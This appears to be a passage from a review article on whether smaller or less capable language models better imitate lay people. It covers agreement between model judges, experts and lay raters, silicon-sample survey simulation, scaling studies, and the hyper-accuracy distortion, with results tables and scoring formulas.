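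More reasoning before answering does not have the same effect as a more capable model. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,000 items that specialists in finance, law and biomedicine had labelled. Four models without built-in reasoning chose the specialists' label for 64 to 69 percent of the items. Telling these models to think step by step lowered each one's average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Two models with built-in reasoning did slightly better than the others, but few of the differences were statistically significant. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models misread the specialised guidelines, in which case longer reasoning would only build on the misreading.

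So a model that is weaker because it reasons less may be just as close to experts as one that reasons more. If so, reducing reasoning effort would be a poor way to make a judge more like a lay person, at least for this kind of labelling.

### Agreement with lay people on other tasks

In JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues' collection of 20 datasets, every model's grades were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. This may not contradict SummEval, because the two groups mostly judged different things. Non-experts' graded ratings covered the plausibility of conversational replies and the quality of news summaries, while experts' included translations, chatbot dialogue and written chains of reasoning. The result could therefore mean that lay ratings are easier for models to match, or only that the plausibility of a reply is easier to judge than a translation.

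On the three graded lay datasets, the better judge also matched lay raters more closely. Among the six models that most reliably gave usable answers, GPT-4o had the highest or joint-highest correlation with lay raters on all three, at 0.69, 0.66 and 0.59. Command R+, which had the lowest average score overall, also had the lowest correlations here, at 0.52, 0.36 and 0.36. Lay people and experts probably agree on much of this material, since most people can tell whether a reply makes sense in a telephone conversation.

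Two Mistral models allow a comparison within one family. Across the ten clearly expert-rated datasets, the published correlations average 0.38 for the larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, and 0.30 for the smaller Mixtral 8x7B. Across the three lay-rated datasets, the averages are 0.54 and 0.56. The larger model was therefore closer to experts but no closer to lay raters. The evidence is thin, because the larger model did better on some of the lay-rated datasets and worse on others. In addition, about an eighth of the smaller model's replies on two of the translation datasets were unusable, and the researchers replaced them with random grades, which lowered its score there.

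In one JUDGE-BENCH dataset, DICES-350, both experts and crowdworkers judged whether the same chatbot replies were safe. The six models agreed with each panel slightly less often than chance would predict, with an average kappa of about −0.1 for both. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowdworkers. The main problem was that the models tended to call replies unsafe or answer that they were unsure, which would lower agreement with both panels however capable the model was.

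In emotional support, trained people can notice things that others miss. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) studied how GPT-5.6 replied to people who vented or asked for advice on Reddit. It distinguished three kinds of behaviour: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's account. For example, a reply is endorsing if it agrees with someone's complaint that their sister ruined a party on purpose.

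Two raters with clinical training scored 60 replies for these behaviours. Lay people, 94 in total, scored those replies and 30 more, with about three people per reply. Two strong models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, also scored the replies. The table shows agreement as weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
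| One trained rater and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Trained raters' average and Qwen | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Trained raters' average and Claude | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Trained raters' average and lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay average and Qwen | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and Claude | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Both models agreed more with the two trained raters than with the lay raters on every behaviour. The lay raters also agreed more with the trained raters than with either model, although for endorsing they agreed with Qwen almost as much. The trained raters were therefore at least as good a proxy for these lay raters as either model.

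Noise in the lay ratings explains some of this. Individual lay raters agreed so little about endorsing (a reliability of 0.08) that an average of three could correlate with anything at about 0.45 at most. Kappas of 0.34 to 0.41 are close to that limit. For soothing, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.74, and the models' agreement with lay raters is well below it. The lay raters also used a simplified version of the scoring guide, so their task was slightly different.

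Endorsement was what lay raters missed most often. By majority vote, they recognised 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. Endorsement also had little effect on their overall opinion. GPT-5.6 endorsed more when prompted to act as a close friend than as a therapist, yet lay people rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. A judge trained to detect endorsement would therefore measure something that hardly affected lay raters' approval. Chi and colleagues tested no weaker judges, so their study does not show whether a model that misses endorsement would miss the same instances as lay people.

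### Literary judgment

In creative writing, how much lay people and experts disagree can depend on which texts they read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from postgraduate creative writing programmes, to imitate passages by 50 well-known authors, and had language models do the same. The writers and 131 lay people then judged pairs of one human and one model imitation without being told which was which. The writers did not judge their own work.

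When the models worked only from examples and instructions in a prompt, the experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of pairs and the lay judges in 44 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After this training, both panels preferred the model's text, the experts in 62 percent of pairs and the lay judges in 69 percent. The gap between the panels shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7.

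Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the extra training removed the clichés and awkward phrases the experts had used to recognise model prose. The judges' written reasons fit this account. Lay judges often praised a text for flowing well or being easy to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's voice and particular images. One lay judge complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also identifies a group of mostly lay readers who favour readable prose and a varied vocabulary.

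If the expert and lay panels differ because only experts notice certain flaws, then a judge's expertise matters only for texts with those flaws. On texts without them, a judge that matches the experts will largely match the lay majority too. It may still match few individual lay readers, because agreement among the lay judges was low (kappa between 0.07 and 0.22).

The clearest evidence that capable models do not follow experts comes from very short stories. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected 431 stories of about five sentences each, written by 59 people and 60 models. Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience served as the experts. Five lay people rated each story in a subset of 273, and three models (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all the stories.

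On a five-point scale for creativity, the experts gave human stories an average of 3.58 and model stories 2.33. The lay raters preferred the model stories, giving them 3.65 and the human stories 2.45. The model judges preferred the model stories even more strongly, giving them 4.26 and the human stories 2.41. None of the three groups was told who had written a story. The lay raters correctly guessed whether the author was a person or a model 81 percent of the time, so their preference didn't come from mistaking models for people.

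Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features of the stories that predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed from that of the others, while lay raters and models gave those stories lower ratings. Lay raters and models also favored stories that used more distinct words. Here a strong model used the same shortcut as lay people, treating elaborate language as a sign of creativity, but relied on it more than they did.

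This result may not generalise. The expert panel was only two graduate students. Research has also repeatedly found that model judges favour text written by models, so these judges may have agreed with lay raters because of that bias. The study tested no small judges, so it can't show whether agreement with lay raters rises or falls with model size. But it does show that a model doesn't have to be weak to judge as lay people do.

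The judging task may matter as well. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers mark individual expressions in short prose passages as original or as awkward in context, and then asked models to find the same expressions. Large reasoning models did this best. Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse, even after training on the writers' markings. Size was not the only reason, because versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro given the same kind of training also did worse.

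Saakyan and colleagues next used GPT-5's markings to predict which of two passages people would prefer. The number of expressions it marked as original predicted the experts' choices, and predicted the crowd's more weakly. The number it marked as awkward predicted only the crowd's choices, and the crowd tended to prefer passages with fewer of them. GPT-5's markings were therefore more useful for predicting experts when they measured originality, and lay people when they measured awkwardness. Some of this difference may be because the experts and the crowd read different texts. GPT-5 was also poor at finding the expressions that the professional writers considered awkward, so it is unsurprising that its count of them didn't predict the experts' choices.

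None of these writing studies varied the size of a judge while holding both panels fixed. The MultiPref dataset would make that possible for ordinary chatbot answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs of answers, each with four human preferences, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The official labels merge all four by majority vote, and the *ResponseRank* experiments trained on one of the four chosen at random, so neither can be used to tell which panel a model follows. Two crowdworkers are too few to establish what lay people think of any one pair, but more than ten thousand pairs should be enough to show whether small judges tend to side with the crowdworkers, or large ones with the graduates.

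## Simulated survey respondents and the effect of model size

Surveys allow larger tests of model size than rating studies do, because national surveys have already recorded the answers of many thousands of people. They also test a different part of lay judgment, since most survey questions ask for opinions, such as how much confidence someone has in banks. Simulated respondents usually go wrong on these questions by expressing the wrong values or by sharing the same values too often. Surveys therefore test how well a model reproduces people's values, and the variation in them, more than how well it reproduces their lack of expertise. They seldom involve hyper-accuracy distortion, in which simulated people know more facts than real people do.

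### How researchers make and score a silicon sample

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) published their full prompts in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, so their procedure is a convenient example. They listed the age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party of real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. For each respondent, they gave the model this list and instructed it to predict how that person would answer a survey question. One question was about confidence in the people running banks, with the options "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any".

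A model can answer a survey question by picking one option, as a respondent would, or by stating a percentage for each. A base model may not follow either instruction, so researchers usually measure the probability it gives to each option's letter instead of using a written answer.

Asking a model for the distribution of answers can give different results from asking it for one answer at a time, because post-trained models are bad at choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a case in which 70 percent of answers should have been A and 30 percent B. The model gave exactly those percentages when asked to describe the distribution, but it answered A in all 200 attempts when asked for a single answer.

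Chen and colleagues then checked how often the model predicted each person's answer, how closely the simulated population matched the real one, and how strongly a demographic trait such as political views predicted the answers in each population.

All of these scores need a point of reference. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark built from 20 collections of human answers, compare the model with a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally common:

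score = 100 × (1 − distance(people, model) / distance(people, uniform))

The distance is total variation distance. A perfect match scores 100, and a model no closer to people than the uniform distribution scores 0. In the earlier example, where people split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three answers, the silicon sample was 0.3 away from them. The uniform distribution is only 0.17 away, so this silicon sample would score −80, even though it put the three answers in the right order. (In practice, SimBench divides by the average distance for a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are themselves uniform.)

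For individual answers, Chen and colleagues used a *demographic lookup* as the baseline. It predicts the most common answer among real people with similar demographics, so a model that can't beat it predicts individual answers no better than a table of past survey results.

### The founding study and the first objections

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories based on demographic details and had it answer as the person described. They argued that a language model has many biases rather than one, corresponding to the attitudes of different groups, and that the right backstory can bring out those of a particular group. They used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for a close match between the model's patterns and those of a human group, and reported strong evidence of it in American politics.

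Other studies soon found problems with simulated respondents. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions matched some demographic groups better than others. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the American National Election Study, a large survey of voters. ChatGPT's averages were close to the survey's, but its answers varied too little, and the statistical relationships between people's traits and their opinions often differed from those in the survey. The results also changed when the prompt was slightly reworded or when the same prompt was run again within three months.

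The optimistic results came from GPT-3, a base model, and the sceptical ones from ChatGPT, a post-trained model, so comparing them does not show whether a larger model would simulate people better.

### What more compute does for base models

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled test of size in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* They used 85 base models with the same architecture, trained on the same collection of web text. The models had between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest compute budget for training was 100 times the smallest. "Weaker" here means trained with less compute, and the test avoids the differences in data and post-training that complicate comparisons between commercial models.

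The models had three tasks:

- For opinions, they predicted how groups in 17 countries and territories had answered the World Values Survey. Each group shared seven characteristics, including age, education and religiosity.
- For behaviour, they predicted people's next choices in a large collection of psychology experiments called Psych-101.
- For life-course forecasts, they predicted what participants in a long-running American study would answer in 2019 from their answers in earlier rounds, which began in 1986.

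Ziems and colleagues measured each model's *loss*, a penalty that grows as its predictions move further from what people did. They fitted a scaling law of the form

log(loss) ≈ α + β × log(compute)

where a negative β means that loss falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute. Loss fell on all three tasks, and compute explained 85 percent of the variation in loss for opinions, 97 percent for behaviour and 88 percent for life-course forecasts. This is strong evidence against the idea that weaker models are generally better proxies, because the models with less compute fitted people's answers worse when everything else about the training was the same.

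Ziems and colleagues tested 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters to see whether more capable models also simulate people better. General capability explained 60 percent of the differences in how well models matched Canadians' opinions, but only 6 percent for Pakistanis and 8 percent for people in Myanmar. The relationship was stronger for places whose largest cities appeared more often in a sample of web text (a rank correlation of 0.8). The more capable models' training data probably contained much more about Canadians than about Pakistanis.

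The forecasts for still larger models should be treated with caution. Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times as much compute would bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This assumes that every tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by the same absolute amount, but under the scaling law the reductions get smaller and the error never reaches zero. For life-course forecasts, they estimate that raising the best model's accuracy from 65 to 70 percent would take over 1,000 times as much compute.

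On some of the psychology experiments, scale barely improved predictions. In a *bandit* experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, as with a row of slot machines. Models with more compute predicted people's choices much better when the payouts were steady and unrelated to one another. More compute made no difference in one experiment where the payouts were related, so that people could apply what they learned from one option to others. It also didn't reliably improve predictions of choices between risky gambles. Ziems and colleagues point out that a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next, which may leave less for any model to learn.

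To rule out that the smaller models had simply struggled with the prompts, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on the experiments. The largest models still had no significant advantage over the smallest on four of the five tasks with the weakest scaling. They did significantly better on the fifth, which involved differences in how people value future rewards, and on two comparison tasks where compute had helped before. A shortage of training data therefore doesn't explain why larger models had no significant advantage on the four tasks.

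On the four tasks where results were flat across model sizes, a researcher would save money and lose little by using a small model, but the small model would not be a better proxy for human respondents.

### Size, post-training and reasoning in SimBench

Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, whereas most simulated respondents come from post-trained ones. SimBench tests 45 models of both kinds, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Its questions cover topics including political opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests, and the models predict how whole groups of people answer them.

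Each doubling of model size raised scores by roughly the same amount. Among Qwen2.5's post-trained models, the 3-billion-parameter version scored −12, the 32-billion version 24 and the 72-billion version 28. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero, meaning their answers were further from people's than a uniform distribution would have been. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, scored 41, but its predictions were still closer on average to the uniform distribution than to the real answers.

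Above about 10 billion parameters, post-trained models generally scored higher than the base models they came from. Below that size they tended to score lower, as did the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which scored −21 after post-training. Part of this reversal may come from how Hu and colleagues collected the answers. They read probabilities directly from base models but had post-trained models write out percentages, a skill that small models may lack. They chose this method because written percentages gave better results than direct probabilities for post-trained models.

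The effect also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, post-training made the models worse. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for giving some probability to every answer people give, while preference training rewards it for concentrating on the answer that scores best.

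More reasoning hardly changed the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason at length, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 at a higher reasoning setting. Prompting models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues suspect deliberation makes the answers too rational for questions people answer quickly. But the losses were small, so weakening a model by cutting its reasoning would do little to make it more like a survey respondent.

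Scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, correlated with SimBench scores at 0.94, though the comparison included only eight models. General knowledge therefore seems to help a model estimate what a population thinks. But the leading models did very badly, often worse than predicting a uniform distribution, on a test of Machiavellian attitudes, a survey of conspiracy beliefs and a set of joke ratings. Hu and colleagues think post-training may discourage models from expressing unusual or socially disapproved views.

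### Predicting individuals and demographic groups

Chen and colleagues found much less benefit from using larger models. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, the latter covering 63 countries, with about 100 respondents per question. They tested Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four are post-trained.

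The table shows their results. "Distance" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real populations, which ranges from 0 to 1, like total variation distance. "Exaggeration" is the model's η² (the share of variation between demographic groups) minus that of real people, given as the median across questions and traits. Accuracy and exaggeration come from the prompt that required a single answer.

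| Survey and model | Individuals predicted correctly | Distance, single answers | Distance, stated percentages | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Llama 8B | 49.6% | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| US: Llama 70B | 56.9% | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.051 |
| US: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.048 |
| US: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| 63 countries: Llama 8B | 17.9% | 0.232 | 0.130 | 0.030 |
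| 63 countries: Llama 70B | 24.9% | 0.293 | 0.046 | 0.136 |
| 63 countries: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 0.382 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| 63 countries: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.107 |

In three of the four comparisons between models from the same family, the more capable model predicted individuals better. But no model beat the demographic lookup, which was right 58.9 percent of the time for Americans and 38.8 percent for the 63 countries. A logistic regression on the same demographic facts reached 62.2 percent for Americans. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the conclusion.

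When each simulated person gave a single answer, the smallest model, Llama 8B, produced the population closest to the real one in both surveys. This is probably because the stronger models kept choosing the most typical answer for each profile, so less common answers disappeared, while Llama 8B's mistakes spread its answers more widely. When the models stated percentages instead, Llama 8B was furthest from the real answers in both surveys. It also failed to give a usable reply 57 percent of the time for the American questions and 85 percent of the time for the international ones.

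Llama 8B also exaggerated demographic differences least, and in both families the more capable model exaggerated them more. This is a disadvantage of the larger models for studying how groups differ, but it is weak evidence that the small model represented those groups more accurately, because a model that answered at random would show no exaggeration either.

The simulations sometimes greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than five percentage points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but by 74 points in Sonnet's simulation. In the American survey, Sonnet misidentified the group with the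 most extreme opinion in half of the comparisons, so a company relying on the simulation could easily target the wrong customers.

The Pew Research Center found the same problem in its own test. Its synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and on some questions nearly all of them gave the same answer (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

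Other research seems to show the opposite, that models ignore demographics. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions on gender, politics and religion for 100 World Values Survey respondents. The models did only slightly better than chance. When the researchers had them write out opinions for people with different traits, the models took the same side on half of the questions regardless of the trait. In one case, a man with a middle level of education had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls, but a model answered "strongly disagree" for him.

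Chen and colleagues suggest that models match each profile to a stereotyped typical answer, which can cause both faults. If two groups get the same typical answer, the difference between them disappears, and if they get different ones, the groups look further apart than they are. In both cases, answers within each group vary less than those of real respondents.

### Newer models and workplace questionnaires

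Newer models can be more capable, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found no general improvement with newer releases. The paper extends their earlier audit of 37 models, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). In both, models used the profiles of real employees to answer a 68-item Lithuanian questionnaire about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. A score from 0 to 1 combined several properties of the sample, including how common each answer was and which answers tended to go together.

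The second audit covered 47 models that generate text. The best scored 0.81, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers (0.82). In five of the ten product lines with successive releases, the newest model scored below an earlier one by more than sampling noise could explain. None of the ten newest models scored above an earlier one by such a margin. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest, at 0.51, while the older and smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.74.

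These rankings are uncertain. Much of the difference between those two models came from one component, an estimate of whether attitudes affect performance through engagement, which is very noisy with 100 simulated people. The models also ran with minimal reasoning. In a separate check against only the 100 employees being simulated, a second group of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average, while the best model scored 0.84, so the score is too crude to identify which model is most like people. Even so, no product line showed a clear benefit from newer releases, and at least one should have if that benefit existed.

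The audit also found too little variation between simulated respondents. With differences between questions removed, 81 percent of the variation in the employees' answers remained, compared with 53 percent for the median model.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Models do better at predicting how an experiment changes people's average answers. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate participants' responses to the material in each condition, then subtracted one condition's average from another's to predict each effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85.

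The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Accuracy remained high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results does not explain it. Leading open models also did well. However, the predictions consistently overestimated effect sizes, which does not lower a correlation. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many treatments at once), but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

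*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compares how well a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and a stronger one, GPT-4, forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, about the same as those of 119 human experts (0.87), while GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07. This is one experiment and two models, and forecasting a result is a different task from answering as a participant.

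Differences between experimental conditions may be easier to predict than opinions because errors shared by the conditions cancel. If a model makes every simulated respondent too generous by the same amount, it will overestimate average donations but can still correctly estimate how much an appeal raises them.

### Why the studies disagree about size

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Larger models are generally better at predicting how a group's answers are distributed, and there is some evidence that more capable models are better at forecasting experimental effects. Individual answers are harder to predict because demographics reveal so little about most opinions. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, a regression using the employees' profiles predicted answers only 1 percent better than other people's answer frequencies did. A more capable model can't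 recover information that the profile doesn't contain. The digital twins that came close to matching people's own consistency were given whole interviews, and versions given only demographic facts did worse.

Larger models can predict individuals' answers better when the profiles are informative. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on American and German political surveys, and the larger ones generally matched individuals better. With a suitable method of collecting answers, some came close to the accuracy of a statistical model trained on the survey itself. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' results, in which larger models often did better but none beat the statistical baselines.

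The type of model and the way it answers also matter. Ziems and colleagues read probabilities from base models, so their results don't guarantee that a larger chatbot will produce a more realistic set of single answers. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025), Cummins varied the model, its reasoning effort and the amount of demographic detail, among other choices. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's summary of the findings, settings that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. A researcher who tries several settings can therefore make almost any size of model look best.

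The population matters for a similar reason to the profile, because a model can only reproduce opinions it has some information about. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name to the prompt raised it to 0.52. A larger model may offer little improvement for people who rarely appear in web text, such as those in Pakistan, but nothing in these studies suggests that a smaller one would represent them better.

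A small model's answers may vary more, but much of that variation doesn't reflect differences between people. Ahnert and colleagues gave models the same questions with the options reordered or with letters in place of the full text. When the models had to choose from a fixed list of options, agreement between the versions (kappa) was 0.74 for models of 32 to 70 billion parameters and 0.18 for models of 1 to 3 billion. Many of the small models' simulated voters changed their vote because the candidates' names appeared in a different order or had letters beside them.

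## Where smaller models imitate people better

Most survey questions ask for opinions, so a capable model has little knowledge to set aside when it answers as someone else. The case for weaker models should be stronger on tasks where people often make mistakes or take less care than they could.

### Guessing facts

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked simulated people to guess the melting point of aluminium. They based the experiment on the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the median of many guesses is often nearly right even when most of the guesses are not. Francis Galton reported a famous example in 1907, in which the median of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was only 9 pounds off, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

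Aher and colleagues asked eight OpenAI models, from the cheap text-ada-001 to GPT-4, ten general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Five came from a 2013 study in which 52 people had answered questions such as how many bones an adult has. Aher and colleagues wrote the other five because the models might have seen the published ones in training. Each prompt named a participant by title and surname, such as Ms. Olson, and the model filled in that person's estimate.

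With text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median guess was exactly right and the middle half of the guesses were identical. Most of text-davinci-003's simulated participants answered all ten questions exactly right. Aher and colleagues named this the *hyper-accuracy distortion*. A real crowd's median can be right because individual errors cancel out, but these simulated participants made almost no errors.

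The same fault can appear in stories that models write. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. In the story, the child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts that to 166 days.

Earlier GPT models did not show the distortion, so Aher and colleagues suggest that the cause may be post-training, which makes models more truthful. They can't separate the effect of post-training from that of model size, because they ranked the models only by price and claimed capability.

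In the other three experiments, the more capable models imitated people better. One was the Ultimatum Game, in which a person accepts or rejects a share of $10 and a rejection leaves both players with nothing. With the strongest model tested, simulated players nearly always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or less, as real people do. With smaller models, the size of the offer made little difference to whether players accepted it. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave every electric shock they were told to give, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40.

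The remaining experiment involved sentences that readers often mistake for ungrammatical, such as "The old man the boat", where they don't notice that "man" is a verb. Only the strongest model reproduced this mistake, so a more capable model can better imitate a human error, at least when the error doesn't come from a lack of knowledge.

Weaker models avoided hyper-accuracy, but this doesn't show that they guessed as people do. The comparison covered only the five of ten questions that had human answers, and it used the median and quartiles for each. A model can match those figures without the reasoning behind a human guess, such as estimating the number of bones in a skeleton from the number of ribs.

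### Careless choices about security and privacy

People often face security and privacy decisions while trying to do something else, and accept a request for their data just to get on with it. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SP-ABCBench, a benchmark built from 15 published studies of people's security and privacy attitudes and choices. Four of its 30 tests cover attitudes, 11 cover behaviour, and 15 cover relationships between measures, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk.

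One study tested 12 models with personas that gave each simulated person's age, sex, education and income. Some smaller models did better than larger ones from the same family. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 60.96 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 scored 50.36. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 63.63 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.49.

These scores combine several scoring rules. For attitudes, d is the standardised difference between the simulated and the published averages:

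attitude score = 100 × (1 − |d| / 2)

For a relationship expressed as a correlation, the score falls from 100 to 0 as the error in the correlation grows from 0 to 0.5. For behaviour, R is how many times as common the behaviour is in one experimental condition as in the other, with the conditions arranged so that R was above 1 in the original study:

behaviour score = 50 × R, if R is 1 or less

behaviour score = 50 + 50 × ln(R) / ln(100), if R is between 1 and 100

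The behaviour rule gives larger effects higher scores, even when they are less accurate. If 70 percent of people revealed sensitive information on a casual-looking website and 50 percent did on a professional-looking one, R would be 1.4. A simulation with exactly those percentages would score 54. A simulation would score 75 if people were ten times as likely to reveal the information on the casual site, and 50 if the design made no difference. A score above 95 requires R to exceed 63. The rule could therefore favour a model of any size that exaggerates the effect of a change in the scenario.

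The differences between models are also small compared with the differences between tests. The 12 averages span 13 points, while scores on individual tests have a standard deviation of 27. An average over 30 tests therefore has a standard error of about 5 points, roughly the gap between the two Gemini models. Comparing the models test by test would be more precise, but Li and colleagues ran no significance tests on the scores. They argue that they could make any difference significant by running more simulations. More simulations would reduce the random variation between runs, but would not show whether the same model would score highest on a different set of 30 tests.

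Among OpenAI's models, the two smallest averaged 60.30 and the larger ones averaged 56.48. Without GPT-4.1, the gap would be less than one point, because GPT-5 scored 60.02 with minimal reasoning and 59.07 with more.

GPT-4.1's disadvantage also depended on the persona. When personas included traits related to the situation being tested, such as a habit of accepting app permissions quickly, GPT-4.1's score rose by 7.4 points and GPT-4.1 Mini's fell by 6.6. With these personas, the larger model scored about three points higher than the smaller one.

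Li and colleagues link the results to the hyper-accuracy distortion and suggest that capable models choose too rationally. This extends the original idea, because most of these tests have no correct answer. Li and colleagues also tried prompts based on bounded rationality, the theory that people decide with limited attention and settle for choices that seem good enough. The prompts told the simulated people to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk as they would in everyday life.

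These prompts produced an average gain of 2.55 points, with no clear pattern by model size. GPT-4.1 gained 3.23 points and GPT-5 gained 2.07, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 2.76 and the larger Flash gained 2.14. If excessive rationality were holding back the larger models, the prompts should have helped them more than the smaller ones.

The prompts improved scores for behaviour and relationships by about three points each but lowered scores for attitudes by 1.85. People tend to describe themselves in surveys as more careful than they are. One simulated person first claimed to be extremely motivated to keep accounts safe, but gave a middling answer that mentioned convenience after the new prompt. Although the second answer is probably closer to how people behave, it is less like what they write on a questionnaire.

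The benchmark does include specific human quirks. For example, real people revealed more sensitive information when they could control which of their answers would be published, but some simulations showed the opposite. Weaker models would have to share such quirks more often than stronger ones to be better proxies, and an average over 30 different tests can't establish that they do.

### A peak at middle size

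Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Is He Extroverted?* that medium-sized models come closest to human judgment. They took 300 questions from the scripts of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*, such as whether one character would join another's band. They gave the models the answering character's age, gender and relationship to the person asking, and had them list what else about the character would affect the answer, such as being shy or short of money.

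Human annotators made lists for the same questions. Su and colleagues measured fidelity with F1, which combines the share of a model's items that the annotators also listed and the share of the annotators' items that the model listed. The table also shows how often the lists mentioned relationships and basic attributes, such as income or occupation.

| Source of the list | Fidelity (F1) | Items about relationships | Items about attributes |
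|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.399 | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.309 | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.393 | 5.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.468 | 14.2% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.374 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Human annotators | – | 25.2% | 6.0% |

Su and colleagues tested only two model sizes in each family. The smaller model did better in the Llama family, and the larger one did better in the Qwen family. They describe an inverted U, with fidelity rising from Llama 8B to Qwen3 32B and then falling at Llama 70B, but this curve combines models from different families, and two sizes are too few to show a rise followed by a fall within either one.

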